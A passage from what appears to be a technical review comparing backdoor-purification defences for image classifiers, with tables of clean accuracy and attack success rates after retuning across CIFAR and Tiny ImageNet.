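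When the algorithm as printed starts, the current and backdoored weights are identical, so d is zero and has no direction. An implementation therefore needs some other first step. Early in training, ρ can also exceed the distance to W₀, which places the temporary weights beyond the backdoored network.

The table gives average results with 5% of the data poisoned, over four attacks on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets.

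| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, before and after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning, PAM | ASR after retuning, exact purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.57% → 92.68% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 2.22% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.14% → 92.38% | 1.23% | 4.97% | 3.25% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.60% → 87.76% | 1.43% | 4.52% | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.83% → 75.56% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
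| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.10% → 68.23% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 0.88% |

PAM came close to exact purification in all of these tests, but lost about 2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. The direction of the step seems to matter. When Min and colleagues combined the same reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM, which steps in whatever direction raises the loss most, retuning restored ASR to between 92% and 100%.

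Against Blend on CIFAR-10, longer steps also lowered the ASR after retuning, from 33.29% at a step of 0.1 to 10.06% at 0.3 and 2.69% at 0.5. Clean accuracy before retuning fell from 94.03% at 0.1 to 91.99% at 0.9. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Min and colleagues used 0.5 against Blend and ISSBA and 0.9 against the other two attacks. A defender who didn't know the attack could not choose the step this way. They also propose a rule that needs only clean images, which is to choose the step length ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed limit, such as 92%.

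PAM did much worse in the BI-BAU experiments than in its original study. After retuning, ASR was 58.10% for BadNets, compared with 3.90% originally, and about 70% or more for Refool, SIG, Narcissus and Adap-Blend. Zhu and colleagues blame the reconstructed triggers, since BTI-DBF has difficulty recovering a trigger when the backdoor shares features with the ordinary task. That fits most of the failures but not BadNets, whose trigger is the easiest to reconstruct. A less suitable step length could explain the BadNets result.

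### Does unlearning the real trigger remove the backdoor?

Exact purification is the strongest evidence that a repair can remove a backdoor without retraining from scratch. Abad and colleagues, however, claim that unlearning the true trigger leaves the backdoor mechanism in place, because their alternative triggers still worked afterwards. The two studies used the true trigger in similar ways but tested the result differently.

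| | Min and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with the real trigger | 10% | 10% |
| Length of the repair | 20 passes | 5 passes |
| CIFAR-10 network | About 94% clean accuracy | About 79% (ResNet-18), first trained on ImageNet |
| Test after the repair | Retraining with the original trigger | New perturbations fitted to each image |
| Control | Clean network, same test | Clean network, original trigger only |

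The most important difference is in what the tests measure. Retuning measures how easily the network relearns one particular trigger, while the search for alternative triggers measures how easily any small change to the input can produce the target class. Both sets of results could be correct, since exact purification could thoroughly block the original trigger and leave the network just as vulnerable to other small changes.

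That second weakness may not be the backdoor, since clean networks probably share it. The altered-trigger tests support this, because altered triggers succeeded on 85% of images in clean CIFAR-10 networks even though the same change was used for every image. Abad and colleagues' results are therefore consistent with complete removal of the backdoor but do not prove it.

The shorter repair may also have left more of the backdoor in place. Five passes may stop the trigger without moving the weights far from those of the backdoored network, and Min and colleagues associate such small changes with a quick return of the backdoor. Abad and colleagues report no retuning test, so the two repairs cannot be compared directly. The repairs also differ in clean accuracy, which is low for Abad and colleagues, and a less accurate network may be easier to fool.

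Other results also suggest that exact purification does not always remove the backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that unlearning the real trigger did not fully stop the input-aware attack. In the BI-BAU tests, retuning after exact purification restored Refool to 70.80% and ISSBA to 26.10%, while Min and colleagues measured 2.47% for ISSBA on the same type of network. Both attacks use patterns that differ between images, so the clean images may have included only some of them. However, the input-aware attack also changes its pattern with each image, and retuning restored it to only 0.80%.

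Refool may also be easy to learn from a few examples, whether or not the network was ever backdoored. BI-BAU's result of 11.60% for the same attack shows that retuning does not teach it to every network, but BI-BAU's adversarial training could have made its network slower to learn any faint pattern. Retuning a clean network on the same Refool images would distinguish between these explanations.
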